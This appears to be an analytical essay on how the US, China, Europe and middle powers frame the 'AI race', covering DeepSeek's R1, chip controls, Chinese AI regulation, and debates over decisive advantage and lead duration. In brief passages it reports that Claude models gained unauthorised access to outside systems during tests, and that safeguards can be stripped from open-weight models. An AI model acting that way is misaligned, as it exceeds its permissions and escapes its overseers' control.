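Governments outside the United States describe AI differently from the US government and can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, which some Americans called a "Sputnik moment", is a useful example because researchers have compared what people wrote about it in the United States and China.

### One chip, four readings

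Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared four sets of writing from the months after the release: US government texts, Chinese state media such as Xinhuanet (the state news agency's website), Reddit posts, and posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They identified the dominant framing in each and examined how writers attached political stories to physical things such as chips and data centres. People who discuss AI on Reddit and Zhihu are unusually keen on technology, so their posts are a poor guide to wider public opinion.

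The four groups differed most clearly over the H800, the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used to train its model. Nvidia had built the chip to a lower specification so that it could sell it in China under US export controls.

US officials focused on gaps in the controls on chip exports to China. The House Select Committee on China accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet, by contrast, said that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI, and that sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate.

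Engineers on Zhihu cheered for DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users mostly connected the chip with Nvidia's share price. Nvidia had lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, when investors feared that efficient models would reduce demand for chips.

Liu and Widder conclude that "who is winning?" is the wrong question, that the race is not simply a fact that commentators describe, and that technology enthusiasts in both countries know this. The posts don't fully support these conclusions. A Reddit user who worries about Nvidia's shares may also believe in the race, and an engineer who points out China's dependence on CUDA is in effect judging how far behind China is. The engineers' comments are more useful as a correction to both governments, since DeepSeek had done well with weaker chips but still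 depended on American technology.

### How the claim can confirm itself

Liu and Widder place the chip under the theme of sovereignty, meaning who controls the technology. Their other themes are scale and openness.

Belief in scale, the idea that more computing power makes AI more capable, already shaped investment, electricity grid planning and export controls before the release of DeepSeek's R1. R1 performed competitively with a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals needed. US officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build data centres quickly, though they could have concluded that the country needed fewer.

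An AI model is "open-weight" if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. Xinhuanet presented Chinese companies' contributions to open-source software as a way to break through the American "technology blockade".

Liu and Widder describe a loop between such claims and the physical world, which they call "discursive-material articulation". Officials assert that there is a race and use the assertion to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions. They then cite the effects of these measures as proof that they were right. For example, export controls led Nvidia to make the H800. A Chinese laboratory did well with it, and US officials used that success to argue for more controls. Data centres can work the same way, because people who believe in scale pay for them, and the finished buildings then seem to confirm the belief.

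The loop can run whether or not the original belief was true, so measures that states take because they expect a race are not evidence of one. Testing whether states are racing requires evidence that the measures did not produce, such as what the Chinese government was planning before the controls.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that officials who assume one country's gain is the other's loss will interpret even defensive or precautionary measures as hostile, and that their response deepens the mistrust between the two governments. Xiao also objects that the race narrative ignores how much the two countries share, including supply chains, researchers and open-source software.

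### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare the models with telecommunications equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

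They found that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They attributed much of this success to state support and to distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). They wrote that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs from American systems. Xinhuanet had credited Chinese progress to pressure from American sanctions.

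Parts of this episode fit Liu and Widder's loop well. In early September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). Days later, three US security agencies warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The chairmen drew on that warning and made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If Congress adopts the ban, later officials will be able to cite it as a sign of how serious the threat is.

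Some of the chairmen's evidence doesn't depend on earlier American policy. The US standards agency, NIST, judged a model from the Chinese company Zhipu to be the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. The chairmen also cite public reports that an attacker in South Korea broke into several large banks and other financial institutions with a Chinese-made tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These dangers are real, but they come more from the models' open weights than from their Chinese origin. The chairmen warn that users can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars because its weights are public. The same would be true of a comparable American open-weight model, the kind they want the country to build.

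The chairmen also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a record of the AI components inside a product, which could help accountability researchers. A customer who gets a harmful answer from a company's chatbot often cannot tell whose model produced it, and the record could show them if companies had to publish it. The committees had a different purpose. The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), describes an investigation into the models' origin, data and training, possible distillation, and how companies acquire them. A company could answer questions on all of these without explaining how its product treats customers.

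### China's plans for AI

The Chinese government's main domestic plans present AI as a means of economic development. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for the "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The guidelines set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) endorsed AI+ and called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and several other technologies. In terms of securitisation theory, the Party seems to treat dependence on foreign technology as an emergency and the spread of AI as ordinary economic policy.

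Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, noticed a similar emphasis at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He recalls in Hendrix's *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (2025) that he heard more about manufacturing and power systems than one would at an American event, where people talk more about AGI and catastrophic risk. Chinese companies were well aware that the US government was trying to hold them back with its chip policy, but Webster did not think competition was the main theme.

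China also has a nationalist AI policy in Hogarth's sense. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* reports that the government, facing US export controls, has made "independent and controllable" AI a key aim and gives the most state support to chips. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy has moved between growth and control since 2017, depending on how the leadership saw the country's economy and its relative technological strength. If they are right, Chinese officials, like American ones, decide how much to regulate AI partly by comparing their country with a rival.

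### What China tells the world

China's international proposals are more conciliatory than its plans for chips. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls on countries to respect one another's sovereignty and laws. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan centred on the United Nations and help for developing countries. Webster contrasts the Chinese plan's collaborative tone with that of the American plan, which has "Winning the race" on its cover. He calls the Chinese plan's language "pretty fluffy" because it commits the government to nothing specific.

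State media use the same themes to answer American race rhetoric. In September 2026 Donald Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, collected replies for the *Global Times*, a state newspaper. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xin Qiang of Fudan University argued that countries should not use AI governance to lock in an existing technological lead. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said the United States could not constrain China's progress. The article thus combines criticism of the idea of a race with reassurance that China won't lose one. Xinhua had been less restrained, celebrating R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere"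 that put China in front.

Some Chinese writers share the suspicion of American motives in Transformer's article. A preface on the business site Huxiu (2026), written for a Chinese translation of an American think tank's report, argues that the report cites "security threats" ultimately to lobby the US government to suppress China. The preface adds that Chinese AI threatens an American monopoly over infrastructure that Washington has used as a weapon, for example by restricting Russia's access to software after the invasion of Ukraine.

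Others treat Chinese companies as representatives of national values, as OpenAI does with American ones. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* summarises a Chinese essay that attributes AI's dangers to the "profit-driven impulses of capital" and expresses hope that DeepSeek, and the socialist system behind it, will produce something better. This framing has the same weakness as the American version.

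### Algorithm rules and the registry

China has binding national rules on many everyday uses of algorithms. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. The rules cover software that ranks posts, suggests videos or assigns orders to delivery riders. Companies must tell users about the algorithm and let them switch off personalised recommendations. Platforms that assign work must protect workers' pay and rest. Companies may not use what they know about customers to charge them unfairly different prices. Webster says some American companies have reportedly tried this.

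The same rules created the algorithm registry. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to register its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The company describes the algorithm's type and use, and submits a self-assessment. The public can look up a short description in the registry, but the assessment goes to the regulator.

Later rules cover deepfakes and generative AI. These rules determine what data developers may use for training, what content a model may produce and what reviews a developer should complete before offering the model to users, according to *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026). Creators have to label AI-generated content conspicuously. Platforms have to keep the label attached as the content spreads and try to detect unlabelled material.

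China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image. Companies comply thoroughly, judging by ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, which describes DeepSeek's chatbot refusing to answer even "who is Xi Jinping?"

In Bovens's terms, the company is the actor and the CAC is the main forum. The company has to explain its algorithm, and the regulator can order changes or impose fines. Customers and workers get channels for complaints and protections that many Americans lack. But the company answers to the same regulator for overcharging a customer and for embarrassing the Party. Nobody outside the state can make the regulator explain its priorities.

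China's rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI also target companies that serve the public, so they do little about the state's own systems. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) contrasts China's diplomatic statements against bias with its extensive use of algorithms to police and control minorities. People under that surveillance have no regulator like the Dutch data protection authority, which could fine a minister. The Chinese state is therefore far less accountable to the public for its algorithms than companies are to the state for theirs.

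### Has official talk of superintelligence changed?

In August 2025, Webster saw nothing in Chinese regulation that seriously addressed existential risk from superintelligence. But the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released the following month, lists preventing loss of control among its principles.

A year later, state media were giving such risks more attention. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a *Global Times* report about three Anthropic researchers who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Chen's article mentions Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. Both warnings came from an American company or its staff, which suited the argument that the United States was being reckless.

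By the autumn of 2026, Chinese state media were discussing loss of control more prominently, but officials' language had changed less. Guo's reply to Amodei, as Chen quotes it, refers to developing AI "for good and for all" and does not mention superintelligence. Liu and Widder note that it was the White House that applied the word to the two governments' dialogue on AI. The Chinese government had not publicly adopted the American idea of a race to superintelligence.

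Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote more bluntly in a popular post, parts of which Irene Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He expected AI to match his own specialised programming within a year. If he stopped working, he wrote, other companies would build the same thing and end his career anyway, so he had to join "the cruel arms race". He also wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that. He was describing competition between companies, and one researcher's post is not evidence of state policy.

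### Governance diplomacy as a bid for power

Several analysts see China's cooperative proposals as another way of competing. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that a country can strengthen its companies abroad by setting standards. If other governments adopt Chinese-style rules, Chinese developers will already comply with them, while American companies will face higher costs and awkward political choices. They note that China's engagement may be more performance than substance, but expect it to bring China diplomatic credit anyway.

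Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expects China to use its proposed world AI cooperation organisation to build agreement among friendly governments before taking shared positions to the United Nations. China already co-chairs, with Zambia, a UN group on helping countries develop AI. The Trump administration made China's strategy easier in early 2026 by leaving several international bodies, including one that promoted human rights online.

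Webster points out that China prefers to work through the United Nations partly because it has a veto there, but that veto applies only in the Security Council. The General Assembly adopted China's 2024 resolution on AI by consensus, so China had to persuade other countries to accept it.

Wang sees a gap between China's rhetoric and its conduct. In September 2024, China did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and refused to endorse a plan for ethical military AI that dozens of countries backed. In 2026, the United States and China both stayed out of a declaration on military AI, so China is not the only country reluctant to accept limits.

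Wang has stronger evidence about the models themselves. A chatbot for a Ugandan language, built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. This supports the House chairmen's point that a model can carry its makers' priorities. China's diplomacy has had limited success, however. Basu finds that developing countries use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without endorsing Beijing's new institutions or wider vision.

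Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to help write international rules so that China doesn't write them alone. Their competitive argument for more engagement with regulation shows that the race narrative need not lead to deregulation.

### What policy texts mean by "safety"

Even if governments agreed on rules, they might mean different things by the same words. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) examined official policy texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They turned each set of texts into a network linking terms that tend to appear near each other.

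Their software moved a window of 15 terms through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To measure how closely two terms x and y belong together, Guo and Zhang used normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also ranked terms by how many other terms they connect to, and by how well connected those other terms are. They take the terms that rank highest on the second measure as the "execution core", a sign of how a government puts its policy into practice.

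| Texts | Most connected terms | Execution core | Terms closest to "safety" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | High risk, AI system | Conformity assessment, notified body | Health (0.517), security (0.319) |
| US | Risk, AI, right | Education, employment, finance | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) |
| China | *Anquan* (safety or security), AI | Generated content, labelling | Stability (0.242), testing (0.226) |

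Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China regulate different things under the same name. The EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale, often from an outside inspector called a notified body. The United States treats it as a system that engineers should make reliable, with separate rules for areas such as employment and finance. China treats it as a service whose output could disturb social order. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and doubt that shared principles can overcome it.

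The European result is the best supported. "Health" appears 83 times in the EU texts, and the EU's AI Act regulates many systems in much the same way as other products. The American result is much weaker. Each use of a word falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" appear in only 15 windows each, which implies that each word occurs about once in the American texts. That is far too little to show what American officials mean by safety. "Right" is also better connected in the American texts than in the European ones, which counts against the claim that only the EU builds its approach around rights.

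The Chinese result has a different problem, which is that *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the network cannot separate the two even where an official meant only one. Guo and Zhang treat the merging of these ideas as a feature of Chinese government, but the vocabulary accounts for part of it.

They also argue that states governing different things cannot really be competing over a single asset, but two countries can compete for the same chips while defining AI differently in their regulations. Their texts are also poor evidence about the race. The texts include Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked, and none of the nearly fifty leading American terms they list is "competition", "dominance" or "China". American rules seem to have used a largely different vocabulary from American race rhetoric, at least in the documents they chose.

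### European sovereignty and the middle powers

European leaders also talk of a race, usually to argue that Europe can still take part. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that "the AI race is far from over" and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment. But the more common European word is "sovereignty". *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, calls it a "fuzzy" political term for not becoming an economic hostage. Europeans think the United States is among those that could put them in that position, and the essay gives the American visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, as an example.

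The essay argues that the arms race metaphor harms "middle powers", the rich and middle-income countries other than the US and China. It is a mistake to project onto nations what may be a nearly zero-sum fight for market share among the biggest AI companies. A middle power's real problem is to find out where it depends on foreign suppliers and which of them it could replace, but the metaphor makes its decision look like a choice between Washington and Beijing. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, so no country is likely to make everything that AI requires.

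Vietnam, for instance, supports a leading domestic company, FPT, and research on models for its own language, while keeping international partnerships. India has built public digital infrastructure that it sells abroad. The essay also recommends supporting open-source models to reduce dependence on the leading foreign companies. But the House chairmen concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete with Chinese ones at the price and performance buyers want. A middle power that follows the advice may therefore replace some of its dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones, although nobody can withdraw a model that the country has already downloaded.

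The essay assumes that AI resembles electricity, a technology that can benefit many countries no matter who develops it first. If a lead in AI could instead become a decisive strategic advantage, middle powers would have good reason to care who won, though most could do little about it.

Sovereignty can help or hinder accountability. A country's courts and regulators can reach a domestic supplier more easily, but a government that is counting on that supplier may not want to be strict with it. Britain already shows some of this tension. Its industrial strategy names AI as an area where British companies should grow, while the government has signalled that it will enforce competition law less vigorously against the dominant technology companies. The Bennett School essay calls this incoherent, because those companies could keep the British ones out of the market.

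## What the race narrative assumes about power

The case for racing depends on five assumptions: that the competition has a finish line, that whoever arrives first gains a decisive strategic advantage, that the lead lasts, that a company's lead is also its nation's lead, and that national power serves the nation's people. Different policies depend on different assumptions. Chip controls could make sense if a lead of a few years matters, even if the race has no end. Being lenient with a company for the country's sake also depends on the last two assumptions.

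### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei makes the fullest recent version of the case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He expects AI companies to build what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. With AI, dictators could watch everyone, tailor propaganda to each citizen and send armed drones after dissidents, all with little human help.

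Amodei thinks such a government could also dominate other countries. If one country's military controlled the geniuses and nobody else had anything similar, a war would be like one "between humans and mice". Nuclear weapons might not deter the leader, because its AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. Other defences would need AI of similar strength, so Amodei thinks defence depends on the balance of power in AI. He doubts the balance would be stable, because each generation of AI can help build the next, which could give the leader a "runaway advantage".

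He hedges most of these steps and accepts that nuclear deterrence may survive, but he argues that the stakes are too high to count on it. A critic therefore has to show that a decisive advantage is very unlikely, not just unlikely, or that trying to prevent it creates dangers of similar size.

Amodei also worries about a stalemate in which no power can defeat the others but each represses its own people. An American lead would do less to prevent this repression, since a government can spy on its citizens with year-old models.

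### Is there a finish line?

Donald Trump's remark that whoever wins AI "wins" implies that the contest will end. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. The paper describes a continuing contest on four fronts: building the most capable models, using AI at home, selling it abroad, and staying politically stable while AI changes the economy.

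The idea of a finish line still appears, though in different words. The paper describes 2026 as a possible "breakaway opportunity" and calls for the United States to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei wants to prevent any authoritarian country from being first to reach the loop in which AI builds better AI. If followers can never catch up once that loop starts, its start is effectively a finish line.

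By Amodei's account, American companies have begun to cross the threshold at which AI helps build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which proposes slowing down, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of this growing ability. Yet he still regards the contest as open. *The Race to What?* (Stefan Bauschard, 2026) describes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects could pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their present lead. If that could still happen, the leaders have not passed a point of no return.

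Progress in AI is also hard to measure. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA points out that in earlier arms races one could count battleships or missiles. There are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that a careful selection can support almost any story. Bauschard notes that one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI working in more factories, schools and hospitals. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, John Rapley (2026) compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner.

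The AI race would have a meaningful finish line if rivals could no longer catch up once one competitor reached a certain capability. Evidence of this would be a gap that kept widening despite rivals' efforts to close it.

### Scharre on arms races

"Arms race" is a narrower term, and Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI doesn't fit it. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires that rivalry between two or more nations make their military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research and development in 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly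 1 per cent and called the contest an "adoption competition".

The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 is a harder case for Wallace. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, an office that tests drones and similar systems and had $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The total request was $1.5 trillion, a 42 per cent rise that is far above Wallace's threshold. The office would have received 3.6 per cent of that total.

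But Congress looked unlikely to provide most of this money. Only $1 billion of the office's funding was in the ordinary budget (Defense One, 2026). The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget bills with a simple majority in the Senate. In November, Senator Chris Coons said Congress was out of time for reconciliation and the final defence total would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The 42 per cent rise implies a previous budget of about $1.06 trillion, so spending would hardly grow. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion and says defence would take 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

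An arms race also needs a second country. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* reports that some researchers think China spends about as much on military AI as the United States. That estimate is about the level of Chinese spending, but Wallace defines an arms race by growth in spending.

None of this answers Amodei, because most investment in AI is private and the advantage he fears would come from companies' data centres. A government with a small military AI budget could gain that advantage by buying or seizing what a company had built. Scharre's classification still holds for the money Congress seemed likely to approve, but he thinks the competition is dangerous. One state's efforts to protect itself can make others less secure and lead them to respond, a problem scholars call the security dilemma.

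### From better software to military dominance

Being first to advanced AI gives a country a decisive strategic advantage only if it can turn better software into overwhelming force. Amadori and colleagues describe how believers expect that to happen. AI would design better chips, relieving the shortages that might slow its own progress. It would then invent weapons, missile defences that undermine mutual nuclear deterrence, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information unreliable. The leading country could use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme, making its position permanent.

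Aschenbrenner adds industrial production. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of "Situational Awareness", he imagines robot factories making millions of missile interceptors and an economy growing by tens of per cent a year. Within a decade, the leaders' economies would dwarf everyone else's.

Critics mostly dispute the assumption that an advantage in software becomes military force. Bauschard points out that someone has to find the minerals for a drone, make its parts, power the factory and move the finished weapon to the war. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, believes that AI will profoundly reorder military power, but he too says much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence industries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures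 could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that other analysts expect theft by spies to make any advantage short-lived.

Scharre (2026) argues that the war with Iran showed how cheap drones and AI let weaker opponents narrow the gap with the American military. This counts against the view that every step ahead in AI adds to military dominance, although a war fought with today's systems is not conclusive evidence about what superintelligence would do.

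The best evidence on the other side comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Whoever has such a model first does gain a real advantage, but in this case early access helped a defender, and the advantage shrinks as people fix the bugs.

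More useful evidence would come from exercises that pit an attacker with the newest model against a defender whose model is six or twelve months older. If the attacker nearly always won, both in computer security and in other areas, a lead of months would matter a great deal. Nobody can run a similar test on nuclear deterrence, so disagreement about that will probably continue.

### Ding on invention and adoption

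Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters so much, even for economic power. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that can improve almost every industry but take decades to spread. He argues that countries rise by spreading these technologies widely, more than by inventing them or dominating a new industry. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose further because it spread machine-based manufacturing through its economy. Japan led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which was better at putting computers to use.

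On this view, a country gains more from training large numbers of ordinary engineers than from having the few best researchers. Ding has also argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so by his theory Americans have less reason to fear a Chinese breakthrough.

Scharre's history of industrialisation supports the view that adoption is important. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. This history also makes Ding's argument less reassuring, because falling behind in adoption was disastrous for the countries that did, though it took about a century.

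Anthropic partly agrees with Ding, accepting in its paper that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. They disagree mainly about how quickly AI will be adopted. Amodei thinks slow adoption will "merely buy us time", because new companies will replace old ones that are slow to use AI. Anthropic's paper says a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn new skills, and AI may supply many of those skills itself. But it can't so easily supply new factories or persuade an army to change how it fights.

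Open-weight models offer a way to test Ding's argument, because companies in most countries can now download models nearly as good as the best. If Ding is right, productivity should grow at very different rates in countries that have access to the same models.

### How long does a lead last?

The comparisons that made China's rapid catch-up in AI famous are now out of date. Stanford University's AI Index and the research organisation Epoch AI published figures on the catch-up, and Anthropic gave its own estimate in May 2026.

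| Measure | What it records | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena scores, from Stanford's 2025 index | Which of two anonymous answers users prefer | Best US model 9.3% ahead of best Chinese model in January 2024, 1.7% in February 2025 |
| The same scores, by type of model | The same preferences | Best closed model 8.0% ahead of best open-weight model, then 1.7% |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | Combined results on many tests | Chinese models seven months behind on average, 2023 to 2025 |
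| Anthropic's estimate, May 2026 | Capability of the leading models | US "at least several months" ahead |
| Chip production, as cited by Anthropic | Total processing power of the chips each company makes | Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and a forecast 2% in 2027 |

User preferences are a poor measure of a model's power, because people may like two chatbots equally even if only one can hack into a bank. Capability tests are better, but outsiders can test only the models they have access to. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, so the gap between laboratories may be larger than the gap between their public products. Open-weight models are also becoming a worse measure of China's capabilities, since Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories increasingly keep their best models private.

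Later accounts do not suggest that the order has changed. Rapley wrote in September 2026 that Chinese models were catching up but still behind, and in November the House chairmen judged the Chinese open-weight models nearly as good as the best American ones. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they are consistent with a lag of months, and neither suggests that China has fallen too far behind to compete.

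Anthropic bases its argument for a lasting American lead on computing power. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments and so find better methods, and better models then help design their successors. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have kept up through smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. It thinks the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if it stopped all three. The forecast depends on policies that governments have not yet carried out, and it comes from a company that competes with the Chinese laboratories. The chip figures support the claim that China is short of computing power, but they cover Huawei's production and leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies use.

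Anthropic has predicted a lasting lead before. In a 2023 pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, it said the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that Chinese laboratories were still only months behind. The 2023 prediction could still come true, because it was about the generations of models after those of 2025 and 2026.

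### When AI speeds up AI research

All the catch-up evidence from before the summer of 2026 comes from a time when people did most of the research, though that was already changing. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produced most of the code at the leading AI companies, when four years earlier it could hardly write one sensible line.

The same lag matters more when progress is faster. Suppose a follower is always six months behind the leader. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every three months, the leader is four times as capable. A follower whose lag in months stays constant can therefore appear to be catching up successfully while the difference in power grows.

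It is harder to say whether the lag itself will grow. A laboratory can use its best model for research without releasing it, and rivals cannot distil a model they have no access to. The leader's advantage in chips also matters more if AI can think of experiments faster than anyone can run them. On the other hand, followers will also have AI that can do research, only slightly less well, and a single theft of a model's weights could wipe out a long lead. Rapley saw no sign in September that Chinese laboratories were close to AI that improves itself. If he is right, the next few generations of models will be a good test. A runaway advantage should lengthen the lag in months as well as widen the gap in capability, and the comparison would have to include unreleased models.

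Even a lasting American lead over China might not mean dominance over everyone else. Chatham House (2026) expects more countries to develop their own AI, helped by high defence spending, and thinks several centres of power may emerge.

### Whose lead is it?

Governments have power over the companies on their territory. They can buy a company's models, restrict its exports and, in an emergency, possibly take it over. Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies because Amodei believes democracies need it. If a government can count on getting the best model first, the company's lead is close to a national lead for military purposes.

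A ranking of countries by their best model does not show how companies and governments use, or could seize, technology from other countries. According to Anthropic's paper, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, and American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Amodei worries about data centres that companies from democracies are building in less democratic countries, whose governments could seize them. American businesses are also building products on Chinese open-weight models.

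Accountability researchers go further and say that the race narrative is wrong about where power lies. The AI Now Institute argues that AI concentrates power in the few companies that own the computing infrastructure, the data and the access to customers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, describes "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" racing for market share and investors' money. He thinks Anthropic is winning that race, and asks why its chief executive should have so much say over how fast the industry moves. Lewis, who is no critic of the industry, also sees the race mainly as a business competition, with revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success.

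Amodei concedes much of this. He ranks AI companies among the actors most likely to misuse AI to gain power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democratic governments and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He writes that companies could use their products to manipulate millions of customers, and that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough to control them. He puts them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and its means of force. That is a good reason to fear governments more if the danger is conquest or mass arrest, but a weaker one if the danger is that a company sets the terms on which everyone else works, borrows or gets information, because a company can do that without an army.

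Cases where a company and its government want different things could be more informative. Talking about national leads is reasonable shorthand if governments usually prevail, but it is misleading if companies usually get their way, as Nvidia did when Washington let it sell H200 chips to China.

### Does national power protect people?

The race narrative draws on an old argument. A country that can't defend itself may lose the freedom to choose its own government, and no domestic regulator can help people who live under foreign coercion. Amodei adds that democratic governments normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens.

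He also explains why AI might weaken those safeguards, which depend partly on how many people must cooperate before a government can do something terrible. A drone army might need only a handful. He notes that the United States government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have gone through so many recordings, but AI could use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a related objection to Aschenbrenner, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

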